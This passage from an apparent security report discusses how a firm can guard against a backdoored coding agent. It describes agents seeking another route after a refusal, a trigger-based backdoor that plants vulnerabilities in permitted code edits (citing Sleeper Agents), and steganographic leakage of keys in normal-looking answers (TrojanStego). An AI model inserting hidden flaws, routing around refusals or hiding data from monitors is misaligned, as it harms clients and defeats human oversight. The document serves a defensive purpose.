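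User review can fail even when the user isn't tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks ordinary, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

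Refusing an action may not prevent the harm either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. This is often useful, but a backdoored agent might reach the same harmful result with a different command, and the software practitioners in the study described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure. A refusal would not necessarily make anyone suspicious, since blocked actions can be common. At Gusto, which uses Anthropic's automated check, about 10% of sessions include one.

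Asking people less often would probably help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plans may have been rejected for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people read a proposal when it seems worth reading. The firm could let its broker handle routine actions and ask a person only about a few, such as releasing code or contacting a new address. Each request would describe what the action will change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

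Setting the rules in advance is also hard because a permission that suits one job may be too broad or too narrow for the next. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed designs and 5 commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated prompts and an automated reviewer whose reasoning they can't see. Many avoid both by turning permission checks off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way. ASD (2026) advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which avoids much of the problem but rules out many of the tasks coding agents are meant for.

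### Harm through permitted work

Some payloads don't need to break any rule. The firm's agent has permission to change the client's code, so it can introduce a security flaw whenever the client's name appears. According to Matsuoka, the trigger in the Sleeper Agents experiments made code up to five times as likely to be vulnerable. The sandbox, the network restrictions and the decoy secrets would show nothing unusual, because the agent would only be editing files it was supposed to edit. The firm would then release the flawed code using its own credentials.

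Ordinary text can also carry secrets. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which models hid 32 bits of data (about four characters) in normal-looking answers. A receiver who knew the method recovered the data 87% of the time from one answer and more than 97% by comparing three. A 256-bit encryption key would take at least eight answers. This is too slow for stealing the client's files, but a key could leak this way if the firm regularly publishes what the agent writes.

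The remaining protection is to check the agent's work, which is separate from approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. A planted flaw can pass every test of whether the program works. The paper also cites a study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to think their code was secure.

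The firm can run security scanners on the code and have it reviewed by a model from an unrelated publisher and by a person who didn't write the request. It should do this for every client, since it doesn't know which name is the trigger. An agent that only gives advice needs the same caution, because a trusted employee with all the required permissions might apply an unsafe setting it recommends. The agent's log would then contain only a conversation.
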